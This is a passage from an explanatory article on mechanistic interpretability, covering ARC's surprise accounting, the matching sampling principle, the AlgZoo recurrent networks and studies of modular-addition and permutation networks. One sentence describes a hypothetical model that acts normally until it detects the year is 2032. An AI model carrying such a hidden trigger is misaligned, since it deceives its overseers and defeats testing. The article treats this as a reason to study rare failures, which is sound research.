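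Counting the bits of optimisation is harder for a trained network, though the total can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights. ARC has passed this test with confidence only on its smallest recurrent networks. Wu did not do the full accounting for the transformer but strongly suspected that the estimator exceeded its budget, which Wu put at roughly the number of weights. An accurate estimate can still fail the test if it relies on too many separate facts about the weights.

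ARC also says that a lookup table is a good enough explanation of memorised facts if nothing has a lower total surprise. In a very small system, however, the explanation with the lowest total may leave out the true reason. A circuit with two inputs that computes (x AND y) OR (NOT x OR NOT y) outputs TRUE for all four input combinations, for the same reason as the larger circuit. By ARC's rules, the total surprise is five bits with the full explanation and four with no explanation. It is lowest, at about 2.7 bits, if we notice only the final OR. Most people would still say that the full explanation is the reason the circuit always outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting measures how well an explanation removes coincidence, and a circuit this small may have too little coincidence to offset the bits that the full explanation adds.

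### What counts as a coincidence?

The scores depend on what someone expected before looking. Noticing that the final gate is an OR counts as one bit only if AND and OR were equally likely. It would count as four bits if the gate could equally have been any of the 16 possible two-input gates, and as only 0.15 bits if nine in ten gates were ORs. ARC uses the term "reference class" for the set of circuits one might have expected, and it has no principled way to choose one.

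The choice of reference class matters little for the logic circuit, because 23 bits is far below 256. It matters more for a trained network, where an explanation passes or fails depending on whether it fits a budget. A researcher free to choose the reference class could make a favoured explanation look less surprising. For networks with real-valued weights, it is also unclear how to measure an explanation's surprise. It could be the explanation's length in bits, how much the explanation changes one's expectations about the network, or the computation needed to use it.

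Surprise accounting resembles the principle of minimum description length, under which the best model is the one that allows the shortest description of some data. But surprise accounting keeps the original circuit and scores explanations of it. Minimum description length, applied to the circuit's 256 outputs, would select a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. That is the simplest model of the data, but it doesn't explain why the original circuit behaves as it does.

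Nobody can check every output of a large network, so researchers would have to start from a sample. If they had seen only that the logic circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs, the 23-bit explanation would probably still take the fewest bits. They could then use it to show that the circuit outputs TRUE on every input.

### Matching random sampling

Since 2025, ARC has mostly worked on an easier test. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs and take the mean, which gives an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the output. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that reasoning from the weights can always do at least as well. Under this matching sampling principle, every type of network has a mechanistic method that takes the weights and an explanation roughly as large as the weights or smaller. The method takes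 about as long as N runs of the network, and its squared error is at most V/N.

An explanation could meet this standard just by containing the answer. To prevent that, ARC gives the network a second input, called the context, chosen at random. The explanation has to be the same for every context, and the method must match sampling on average across contexts, so the explanation has to cover many questions about the network.

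Suppose a network takes 100 bits as input, but only the first ten affect its output. It happens to output 1 for about 49% of the combinations of those ten. It takes about 10,000 random runs to distinguish this reliably from 50%. Someone who knows that only the first ten bits matter can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact figure.

The word "mechanistic" excludes sampling under another name, but Mike Winer of ARC acknowledged in June 2026 that it has no clear definition. His rule of thumb is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. For example, if someone checks 1,000 random whole numbers up to 2³⁰ and finds that 520 have an even number of prime factors, sampling gives an estimate of 52% for the whole range. A mechanistic method might start from 50%, because there is no obvious reason to favour even or odd, and correct only for the numbers it has checked,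 which would leave its estimate at almost exactly 50%.

This caution is useful when a network might behave well on every input that people test. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Knowing the structure behind a rare event can also make its probability much easier to estimate. If a failure needs three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the failure directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each one separately with a few million samples in all.

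### ARC's results so far

In 2025, ARC reported methods that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems with randomly chosen ingredients. One problem was to estimate how often a random point satisfies a long list of random linear conditions. ARC had also made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer was trained.

The main result is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026). Gabriel Wu, who wrote the transformer estimator, is a different person. The paper studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. MLPs are networks of fully connected layers. The method works out how the weights transform the whole distribution of inputs, one layer at a time, without running the network on any particular input.

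The simplest case is a single ReLU neuron whose input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging over 10,000 random inputs would typically miss this by about 0.006. In a deeper network, the values no longer follow a bell curve after the first ReLU, so an exact calculation usually isn't feasible. The method instead tracks cumulants. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more of them takes longer but usually gives a better estimate.

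Wu and colleagues proved that the method needs less computation than sampling, by a factor equal to the network's width, when depth is fixed and the required error is small enough. The proof assumes polynomials in place of ReLU. In tests on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

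The method also estimated the probabilities of rare events well. With about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take, it estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30%. That many samples would usually have included no such events.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that on real hardware the method often takes longer than sampling, because nobody has optimised the code. A more serious limitation is that random networks have not learned anything. The method works well on them because there is little structure to find, so its success is little evidence that anyone can explain a trained network. Training can make particular higher-order relationships important, and the method would need some advice about which ones to track. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update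 the advice each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

There is little evidence so far for the inductive step. Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of using structure in this way, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, says that matching sampling is "a practical intermediate target" but can be surprisingly difficult even for tiny trained networks. ARC has launched a public contest to improve its estimates, though again for random networks.

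The matching sampling principle also seems hard to refute, because if a method fails on some network, ARC can reply that the explanation left out some structure. Repeated failure would be stronger evidence against a stricter version of the principle, which requires that another algorithm be able to find the explanation in about the time it took to train the network. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, says it is very likely that everything a computer does has a good explanation, but puts the chance that finding one is not much harder than training the network at less than 50-50. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary.

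### Can an explanation be good if nobody can read it?

ARC's tests leave out legibility, one of the five criteria that researchers use. The method for random networks tracks thousands of statistics to produce an accurate number, but nobody would learn how the network works, in any ordinary sense, by reading those statistics. Someone could reasonably object that this method lets us predict a network without understanding it.

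ARC largely accepts the description. *Competing with sampling* states that its goal is not human understanding. ARC expects trained networks to contain structures too complex for anyone to understand fully, so an explanation may be as long as the network and just as hard to read. Another algorithm would use the explanation to answer people's questions. ARC has called its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not "interpretability".

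This view has some merit, because an algorithm that could reliably answer Craver's what-if questions would do much of what people want from an explanation. A readable explanation can also leave a lot out. "Attend to the largest number and copy it" is easy to follow, but the short proofs that rely on it most heavily guarantee an accuracy far below the network's true accuracy.

However, an estimator can only estimate what someone has specified precisely, including which inputs to consider. It could show that the three-neuron XOR network is right on every pair of bits without showing what the network outputs for (2, 0), which anyone can see from the formula.

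## How large a network has been fully understood?

The largest network that ARC says it "more-or-less" fully understands has 32 weights. The next one it studied closely has 432, and ARC did not succeed in fully understanding it. Both belong to the family that ARC has spent by far the most time on, whose networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list. This family is one of four in AlgZoo, which ARC released in January 2026.

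Every network in the family follows the same rule as the hand-written two-neuron network. A network with d neurons for lists of n numbers has d input weights, d² recurrent weights and nd output weights.

| Weights | Neurons | Numbers in list | ReLU operations per list | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 98.5% | More or less |
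| 432 | 16 | 10 | 160 | 95.3% | No |

The accuracies are for random lists whose numbers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

### Ten weights

ARC first rescaled the two neurons so that their input weights became 1 and −1, which does not change the function the network computes. The recurrent weight matrix Whh then has rows (−a, b) and (c, −d), where a and d are positive and at most 1, and b and c are at least 1. In the hand-written version, all four equal 1.

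The network's answer depends only on Δ, the second logit minus the first. Δ should be positive when the second number is smaller and negative when it is larger. Given the signs of the output weights, Δ equals q times the second neuron's activation minus p times the first's, for some positive p and q.

Suppose the first number, x(0), is positive. The hidden state after one step is (x(0), 0), so in the next step the neurons compute ReLU(x(1) − a x(0)) and ReLU(c x(0) − x(1)). The size of the second number, x(1), determines which of these are above zero.

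| Second number x(1) | Neurons above zero | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Above c x(0) | First | pa x(0) − p x(1) |
| Between a x(0) and c x(0) | Both | (pa + qc) x(0) − (p + q) x(1) |
| Below a x(0) | Second | qc x(0) − q x(1) |

In the top row the second number is larger, and Δ is always negative because a is at most 1. In the bottom row the second number is smaller, and Δ is always positive because c is at least 1. Mistakes can therefore happen only in the middle row, which contains the pairs of nearly equal numbers. The network is correct on all of these pairs only if pa + qc equals p + q. The weights don't have to be 1. If p equals q, for example, a = 0.5 and c = 1.5 also work. A negative first number gives three more regions with the same pattern, for six in all.

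Training made the two coefficients in the middle regions equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, and the error rate can be calculated from that figure. Each pair of numbers can be plotted as a point on a plane. The network should change its answer along the diagonal, where the numbers are equal, but it changes along a line whose slope is off by 1/2,048, which tilts the line by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The network is wrong for points between the two lines, which form two thin slivers on opposite sides of the origin with a combined angle of 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is 2π radians, and the random points are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the network should fail on about 1 pair in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 1 in 13,000. ARC measured an error rate very close to this. The calculation takes a few operations, while random sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to get as close.

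ARC also added up the surprise of the explanation:

- Checking the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four recurrent weights was larger or smaller than 1 in size, took 14 bits.
- Checking which coefficient of Δ was larger in each of the four outer regions took 4 bits.
- Finding that the coefficients nearly match in the two middle regions took 22 bits, or 11 for each region, because 2¹¹ is 2,048.

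Rescaling the neurons and working out the form of the regions added no surprise, because neither step depends on the weights' particular values. Almost no surprise remained afterwards, since the calculation was nearly exact. The total is therefore about 40 bits. ARC judges, without a count, that this plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, because training probably had to make the middle coefficients almost equal. The total may be slightly too high, because in the algebra above the sizes of the recurrent weights already determine which coefficient is larger in each outer region, so 36 bits would be enough.

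### Why the same method fails on deeper networks

ARC acknowledges that it essentially checked the regions one by one. That is reasonable with six regions, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The 432-weight network applies ReLU 160 times to each list, and each time ReLU either keeps a value or replaces it with zero. Most of the 2¹⁶⁰ combinations of these outcomes cannot occur, but the number that can is probably still enormous.

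Even with unlimited computing time, checking every region would not count as understanding by ARC's standard. If each of the 432 weights takes up 32 bits, the network holds 13,824 bits, which is the upper limit on the optimisation that went into it. An explanation that used one bit for each of 14,000 regions would exceed that limit. It would resemble a lookup table, giving a correct entry for every region without explaining why the entries fit together.

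The number of weights is only a rough guide to this difficulty. A linear network that sums the last 100 inputs can have more than 10,000 weights but has just one region.

### Thirty-two weights

A network that reads three numbers instead of two is already deep enough that ARC would not accept a purely brute-force explanation of it. ARC shortened the analysis by using approximate symmetries, which let one part of a calculation stand in for another. These are looser than the exact symmetries that connect equivalent sets of weights.

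In the ten-weight network, for example, if a equals d, b equals c and p equals q, then reversing the sign of both inputs just swaps the two neurons' values. Checking the three regions where the first number is positive therefore also shows what happens in the other three. If the weights match only roughly, this shortcut introduces some error.

ARC estimated the 32-weight network's accuracy in two ways, using different approximate symmetries and different amounts of computation. It tested both estimates on noisy copies of the network, as Gabriel Wu did for the transformer, and roughly matched the efficiency of random sampling.

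ARC is less certain about surprise accounting, so it says only that it "more-or-less" understands the network. Approximate symmetries make the total harder to judge, because someone has to either describe each mismatch, which takes more bits, or leave it as unexplained error. The budget is also uncertain, as it was for the ten-weight network.

The analysis did allow ARC to write a better network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy, which reduces mistakes from about 1 list in 67 to 1 in 10,000. This is good evidence that ARC knows how a network can do the task. But the improved network avoids nearly all of the trained network's mistakes, so ARC can't use it to explain why the trained network makes them.

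### Running maxima in the 432-weight network

For the 432-weight network, ARC looked for neurons whose values have a simple meaning. After rescaling, it found five with few strong connections and weights close to 1, −1 or 0. Two of them, neurons 2 and 4, receive almost nothing from the rest of the network. If n2 and n4 are their current values and x is the next input, their weights give approximately

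new n2 = ReLU(n2 + n4)

new n4 = ReLU(x − n2 − n4)

The sum of these neurons' values, n2 + n4, is always the largest of 0 and all the inputs so far. Suppose this is true before the latest input, x, and call the sum M. M is never negative, so the new n2 is M. The new n4 is ReLU(x − M), which is x − M if x is larger than M and 0 otherwise. The two new values therefore add up to max(x, M), the maximum including x. The sum starts at 0, so the same reasoning works at every step. Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds any amount by which the latest input exceeds it.

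Three more neurons build on this pair:

new n7 = ReLU(n2 + n4 − x)

new n6 = ReLU(n2 − x)

new n1 = ReLU(n2 + n4 + n6 − n7 − x)

By the same identity, neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest one. Neuron 6 uses n2 alone, which is one step out of date, so its maximum leaves out the number just before the latest. The difference n6 − n7 is therefore the maximum without that number minus the full maximum. Adding the full maximum, n2 + n4, leaves the maximum without that number. Another input has arrived by the time neuron 1 uses this value, so neuron 1 leaves out the number two places before the latest.

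ARC calls such values leave-one-out maxima. The list 2, 6, 3, 1 shows how they develop.

| Latest number | n2 | n4 | n7 | n6 | n1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

In the last row, neuron 1 leaves out the 6. Its value is 2, and adding back the latest number, 1, gives 3, the second-largest number in the list. Leaving out any other number would give 6.

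These maxima give the value of the second-largest number but not its position. The lists (6, 3, 2, 1) and (6, 2, 3, 1) have the same four leave-one-out maxima but different answers. A network that relies on these maxima also needs some record of the order in which the numbers arrived.

ARC generalised the pattern and used it to write by hand a 22-neuron network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima. The network gets 99% of lists right.

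### What the explanation leaves out

The five neurons make up less than a third of the hidden state. Most of the other eleven have many strong connections, so ARC could not read their roles from the weights in the same way.

ARC also hasn't matched most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-written one. The trained network has six fewer neurons, so it must either combine the roles of several hand-written neurons or do part of the task differently. The hand-written network is what Craver calls a how-possibly model, because it shows a way to do the task that may not be the way the trained network does it.

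The last gap is approximation error. The derivation treats weights near 1 as exactly 1, and the resulting errors compound, as they do when MIPS rounds a recurrent weight. If neuron 2's recurrent weights were 0.99, for example, a stored maximum of 2 would fall to about 1.83 after nine more steps, which could put it below the second-largest number. Neuron 1 depends on neurons 2, 4, 6 and 7, so their errors carry over to it, in addition to its own.

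ARC considers the explanation incomplete because it has not led to an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC expects that a good estimate would have to combine this kind of analysis with the region-checking and symmetries that worked on the smaller networks, and that an algorithm would have to carry out most of this.

### The open challenge

ARC has issued a public challenge to find a mechanistic method that estimates the 432-weight network's accuracy as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Without any analysis, one could guess 10%, because there are ten positions to choose from. ARC would count that as a mechanistic estimate, but a very crude one.

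Matching the efficiency of random sampling is a much higher standard. One run of the network takes a little under 3,000 multiplications, and 100 random runs typically estimate its accuracy to within about two percentage points. A mechanistic method would have to estimate the accuracy as well with the same amount of computation, about 300,000 multiplications, on average over either noisy copies of the network or networks trained from different random starts. ARC provides five more trained networks of the same design. ARC would consider success on this network, or on most of the larger ones in AlgZoo, a major research breakthrough.

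Readers who commented on ARC's post have made some progress. One of them studied what neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 each receive from the hidden state before the next input arrives. This is close to a weighted sum of the largest number so far and the second-largest, with zero in place of the second-largest if it is negative. The coefficients depend on how long ago the largest number appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation (R² = 0.992), though the figure was nearer 95% for some subsets.

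The formula fits ARC's analysis where the two overlap. A leave-one-out maximum equals the largest number so far, unless that is the number left out, in which case it equals the second-largest or zero. The coefficients are then 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, depending on when the largest number appeared. ARC started from the weights and the commenter from the neurons' observed values, so their agreement is good evidence about neurons 1, 6 and 7. The commenter could only partly explain how the weights produce the formula, and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

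Another commenter, Keane, studied the whole network. Disabling almost any neuron sharply reduced its accuracy, so it doesn't seem to contain a small circuit that can do the task alone. But when Keane set every number except the two largest to zero, the network got every list right. On these simpler lists, the hidden state follows a spiral over time, and the output weights convert the angle along the spiral into a position. A shift about a quarter of the size distinguishes lists in which the largest number comes before the second-largest from lists in which it comes after.

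Jacob Hilton, who wrote ARC's post, replied that Keane seemed to be getting close, and asked for an accuracy estimate based on this argument. Hilton added that this would mean deducing correlations from the weights instead of just observing them. Under the rule of thumb from Mike Winer of ARC, a correlation between two neurons on 100 samples is no reason to assume they are correlated in general. The rule also excludes the R² of 0.992, because it comes from running the network.

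Neuron 4 is a simple example of what Hilton was asking for. Its weights imply that it is above zero only when the latest number is positive and larger than every earlier one. The last of ten random numbers is the largest one time in ten, so neuron 4 should end above zero for about a tenth of all lists. We can calculate this fraction without running the network if we treat the weights as exactly 1 and −1.

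Keane then worked out which ReLUs are active at each step. With that pattern fixed, every step is linear, so the steps multiply into a single matrix. Each combination of positions for the two largest numbers needs its own matrix, so lists of ten need 90. Their effect on the logits is fairly simple. Three directions account for 94–98% of the variation in the logits when the largest number comes first, and one direction accounts for 87–93% when it comes second.

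This is a promising account of the network on an easier task. The network fails on 4.7% of full lists but never on the simplified lists, so its mistakes must depend on the eight smaller numbers. Estimating accuracy from the simplified lists alone would give 100%, which misses the true 95.3% by about as much as a random sample of 20 runs typically does.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a solution to the challenge, with or without AI. ARC has a separate public contest for random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) announces at least $100,000 in prizes for that contest, which starts with networks that have eight hidden layers of 256 neurons.

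AI has had more success with ARC's formal questions. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report on a conjecture that a mechanistic method can always beat random sampling by at least a small margin. An internal OpenAI model disproved it, and ARC verified the counterexample in the proof checker Lean. ARC had hoped to use the conjecture to replace the informal word "mechanistic" with a formal property that AI systems could search for.

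The lack of a formal definition also affects the 432-weight challenge. Hilton and colleagues point out that quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which run the network on evenly spread inputs instead of random ones, often beat random sampling but are not mechanistic. An AI system instructed only to beat sampling could return such a method, so someone would still have to judge whether its answer came from reasoning about the weights.

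Failure on this network would not refute ARC's matching sampling principle. Wu and colleagues conjecture only that a mechanistic method can match sampling if it has access to the training history or whatever other process selected the weights. Winer's reason for this condition is that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except what it outputs. Studying the finished weights of a network scrambled in this way would be hopeless. But ordinary training isn't designed to hide anything, and five of this network's neurons are already readable, so scrambling is not a convincing explanation for failure here.

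### Is the bar too high?

ARC's standard may require more than understanding. Many people understand long division without knowing how often they make mistakes, and someone could similarly understand a network's algorithm without being able to calculate its error rate. The error rate also depends on the inputs, even when the mechanism stays the same. The ten-weight network fails on about 1 random pair in 13,000, but it would never fail if the two numbers always differed by at least 1%.

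*Returning to ARC* defends the higher standard by comparing it with practice in physics and mathematics. Christiano argues that if simulated billiard balls unexpectedly favoured one side of the table, physicists and mathematicians would keep working until their analysis of the mechanism roughly agreed with the result. On this view, a wrong prediction is a sign that the explanation has missed something, however sensible it sounds.

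The leave-one-out account of the 432-weight network is a good example. If the trained network worked like the hand-written one, it would be right about 99% of the time. It makes nearly five times as many mistakes as that would imply, so it must be doing something different on at least some lists. This is easy to miss without comparing the two error rates.

Others question whether full understanding is worth the effort. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe moving during 2025 from ambitious reverse engineering to work aimed directly at practical problems. Their choice of priorities is reasonable, but it doesn't settle what full understanding would require.

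The objection to ARC's standard is strongest for the ten-weight network, where the exact error rate adds little once we know that the network subtracts one number from the other. The objection is much weaker for the 432-weight network, because nobody has worked out the whole algorithm. The roles of most of its neurons have not been derived from the weights, and Keane's account of the output covers only lists with two nonzero numbers.

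A less demanding test would be to say which inputs a network gets wrong, and why, without calculating how often they occur. The ten-weight network passes because it makes mistakes only on pairs that differ by less than about 1 part in 2,000. For the 432-weight network, someone would have to say which arrangements of the eight smaller numbers lead to a wrong answer. Anyone who knew the algorithm should be able to do that, even if the error rate were too hard to calculate.

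## Does explaining one network explain how the task is done?

An explanation of the 432-weight network might not apply to the five other networks of the same design that ARC provides, because each came from a separate training run. To learn how networks in general do a task, researchers have to compare several of them. They have done this most thoroughly for modular addition, which means adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed number called the modulus, and keeping the remainder. Clocks use a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

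### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the network learned to add nearly all the others correctly.

They found that the network turns each number into an angle. At frequency k, each step from one number to the next is a turn of 360k/113 degrees. If a, b and a possible answer c have the angles A, B and C, the algorithm has three steps:

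1. Look up the cosine and sine of A and B.
2. Combine them into cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. Give each possible answer the score cos(A + B − C), which is highest when C matches A + B.

On a clock face with frequency 1, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 3 is at 90 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The second step gives a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, so the answer is 1.

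With a single frequency, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, so the network adds up the scores from five frequencies to widen the gap. The wider gap is already clear on the clock face with frequencies 1 and 5.

| Distance from the right answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
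| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The second frequency increases the right answer's lead from 0.13 to 1.

The evidence for this account came from every part of the network:

- The weights that encode the input numbers use only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and only five of these matter later.
- The weights from the neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of cosines and sines at those five frequencies. Combining the neurons' values with these weights gives close matches to cos(A + B) and sin(A + B).
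- Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.
- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%.

The removals are the strongest evidence because they test whether the network depends on these frequencies. The account also helped explain why the network memorised its training examples early, but its accuracy on other pairs jumped only after about 10,000 rounds of training. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the algorithm had been forming gradually well before the jump.

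But the account had the kind of gap that Machamer and colleagues warn about. The second step multiplies cosines and sines. Nanda and colleagues showed that the results appear in the neurons, but they did not show how ReLU neurons produce them.

### Averaging instead of adding

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this method the clock algorithm. They trained similar transformers to add modulo 59, but in some they fixed the attention so that both inputs always had equal weight. Those networks also placed the numbers on circles, but then averaged the two points instead of adding their angles.

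The average of two points on a circle lies inside it. On a clock face, the average of 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15 degrees, measured from 12. Doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, the position of 1. The average of 6 and 7 lies in the opposite direction, at 195 degrees, and doubling that gives 390 degrees, which is the same as 30. The averages of all pairs with the same answer therefore lie on one line through the centre. The points closest to each line form two opposite slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm.

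The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The average of 1 and 7 is exactly at the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, so the network cannot tell which pair it received. In general, the pizza algorithm gives each answer the score

|cos((A − B)/2)| cos(A + B − C)

The first factor, the average's distance from the centre, is missing from the clock's score. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell from 100% to 32.8%.

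Both algorithms use circles, so finding circles in a network doesn't show which algorithm it uses. Zhong and colleagues therefore tested the computation that follows. In the pizza algorithm, only the average of the two inputs' positions matters, so a small change to either position should have the same effect on the output. The effects were 99% similar in the pizza network and 33% similar in the clock network. The pizza network's logit for the right answer also depended strongly on the difference between the inputs. When only one circle was left in place, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in that network's logits, and the clock formula for about 75%.

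### What decides which algorithm a network learns

To see what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers that mixed ordinary attention with fixed, equal attention in different proportions. Networks with mostly ordinary attention tended to learn the clock, and those with mostly fixed attention tended to learn the pizza. The switch between the two was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention before they learned the clock.

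The likely reason is that attention can multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, as the clock algorithm requires. The pizza algorithm only needs absolute values, and two ReLU neurons can compute one, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). This is only a tendency, since Zhong and colleagues also found, after several attempts, a very wide transformer with ordinary attention that had learned the pizza algorithm.

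The two algorithms also do not explain most of the successful networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and at most 12% of those with two to four layers passed a strict test for circles. Zhong and colleagues left the networks that failed the test for later study. Some of these arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

### How neurons double an angle

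The pizza account had a gap too, since it didn't explain how the ReLU neurons double the angle. To check that they do, Zhong and colleagues mainly ran them on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how the neurons do it in *Modular addition without black-boxes*.

Each neuron has a preferred angle, or phase, φ. If S is the direction of the average, and we ignore the average's distance from the centre, the neuron contributes

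ReLU(cos(S + φ)) cos(C + 2φ)

to the score for C. The important detail is that the phase doubles between the neuron's input and its output. If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one rectangle. The exact area is ⅔ cos(2S − C), which is highest when C is twice S.

The approximation improves quickly as neurons are added. For the clock-face pair 10 and 3, S is 15 degrees. With four evenly spaced neurons, the highest score is at 0 degrees, which is the wrong answer. With eight, it is at about 27 degrees, close enough to 30 to select the correct answer, 1.

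In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the neurons' sum differed from the exact area by 3–5%. They also used the approach of Gross and colleagues to derive a guaranteed limit on the error from the weights alone. The limit was 48–70%, which is loose but much better than no guarantee. They trained 151 networks in all, and in 100 of these, every neuron used the same main frequency for its input and output. The error was under 10% for 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks.

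Although this was supposed to be a pizza network, the clock formula matched its logits better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker signal in each neuron at twice its main frequency. That signal adds a multiple of −cos(A − B) to the factor |cos((A − B)/2)|, so it raises the factor most when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. With a multiple of 0.4, for example, the combined factor ranges from about 0.4 to 0.7 instead of from 0 to 1.

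Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles at twice the main frequency, but thought they hardly mattered by the end of training. In this network, this weaker signal made a pizza mechanism produce clock-like outputs, so classifying the network by its logits alone would have identified the wrong algorithm.

### Two accounts of the same permutation networks

Modular addition is a group operation, which combines two things of the same kind into a third in a way that can always be undone. Another group operation combines rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 of these rearrangements, or permutations, and doing any two in a row has the same effect as doing a single one.

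In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed one algorithm for all tasks that combine two members of a mathematical group. It uses representations, which assign a matrix to each member so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations, so the clock algorithm is a special case.

For permutations a and b, the network is supposed to look up their matrices, multiply them, and then multiply the result by the matrix that undoes each possible answer c. If c is right, the final product is the identity matrix. Each answer's score is the trace of its final product, or the sum of the diagonal entries, which is highest for the identity. With ordinary 5 × 5 permutation matrices, the trace is the number of objects that end up where they started. The main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied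 relied mostly on a 4 × 4 version whose trace is one less.

Two representations accounted for about 85% of the variation in that network's logits. Removing the neurons' signal for the product of the two main matrices destroyed the network's performance. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network was multiplying matrices.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied networks of the same design and disagreed. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number. Nearly every neuron instead sorted permutations into cosets, such as the set of all permutations that move object 1 to position 5.

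One kind of neuron tests whether the combined permutation moves a given object to a given position, such as object 1 to position 5. It assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to positions 1 to 5. The first permutation moves object 1 to some position, and the second moves the object in some position to position 5. The neuron subtracts the value of the second of these positions from the value of the first. If the positions are the same, the difference is zero and object 1 ends up in position 5. Otherwise the difference is positive or negative, and a second neuron with the signs reversed covers the negative cases. Five objects and five positions make 25 such tests, which together identify any permutation.

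Both accounts predict the same logits, because the number of objects that the right answer and c move to the same position equals the trace of the 5 × 5 matrix. Stander and colleagues therefore changed the networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%. The matrix account did not predict that replacing ReLU with the absolute value would reduce the loss, as it did, but we would expect this if ReLU were discarding half of each neuron's test.

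### Testing the accounts with proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier accounts were right about individual neurons but incomplete about how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how ReLU neurons multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues' coset account allowed many possible choices of weights, including some that would not do the task. The interventions had not exposed this gap, and they still appeared to support the coset account when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network it could not describe.

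Their own account starts from a set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. For permutations of four objects, the vectors can point to the corners of a tetrahedron. For five objects, they are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors (25 pairs for five objects), and all of these neurons measure the vectors along one shared direction. The score for a possible answer then depends only on how it differs from the right one. An idealised network of this kind treats every pair of inputs alike, so checking one pair of inputs is enough.

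To test the account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a compact proof. They checked the idealised network on one pair of inputs, then proved a limit on how far the trained network's scores could differ from the idealised network's. They did this for 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects, and also wrote a similar proof based on cosets.

| Method | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|
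| Run every input | 100% |
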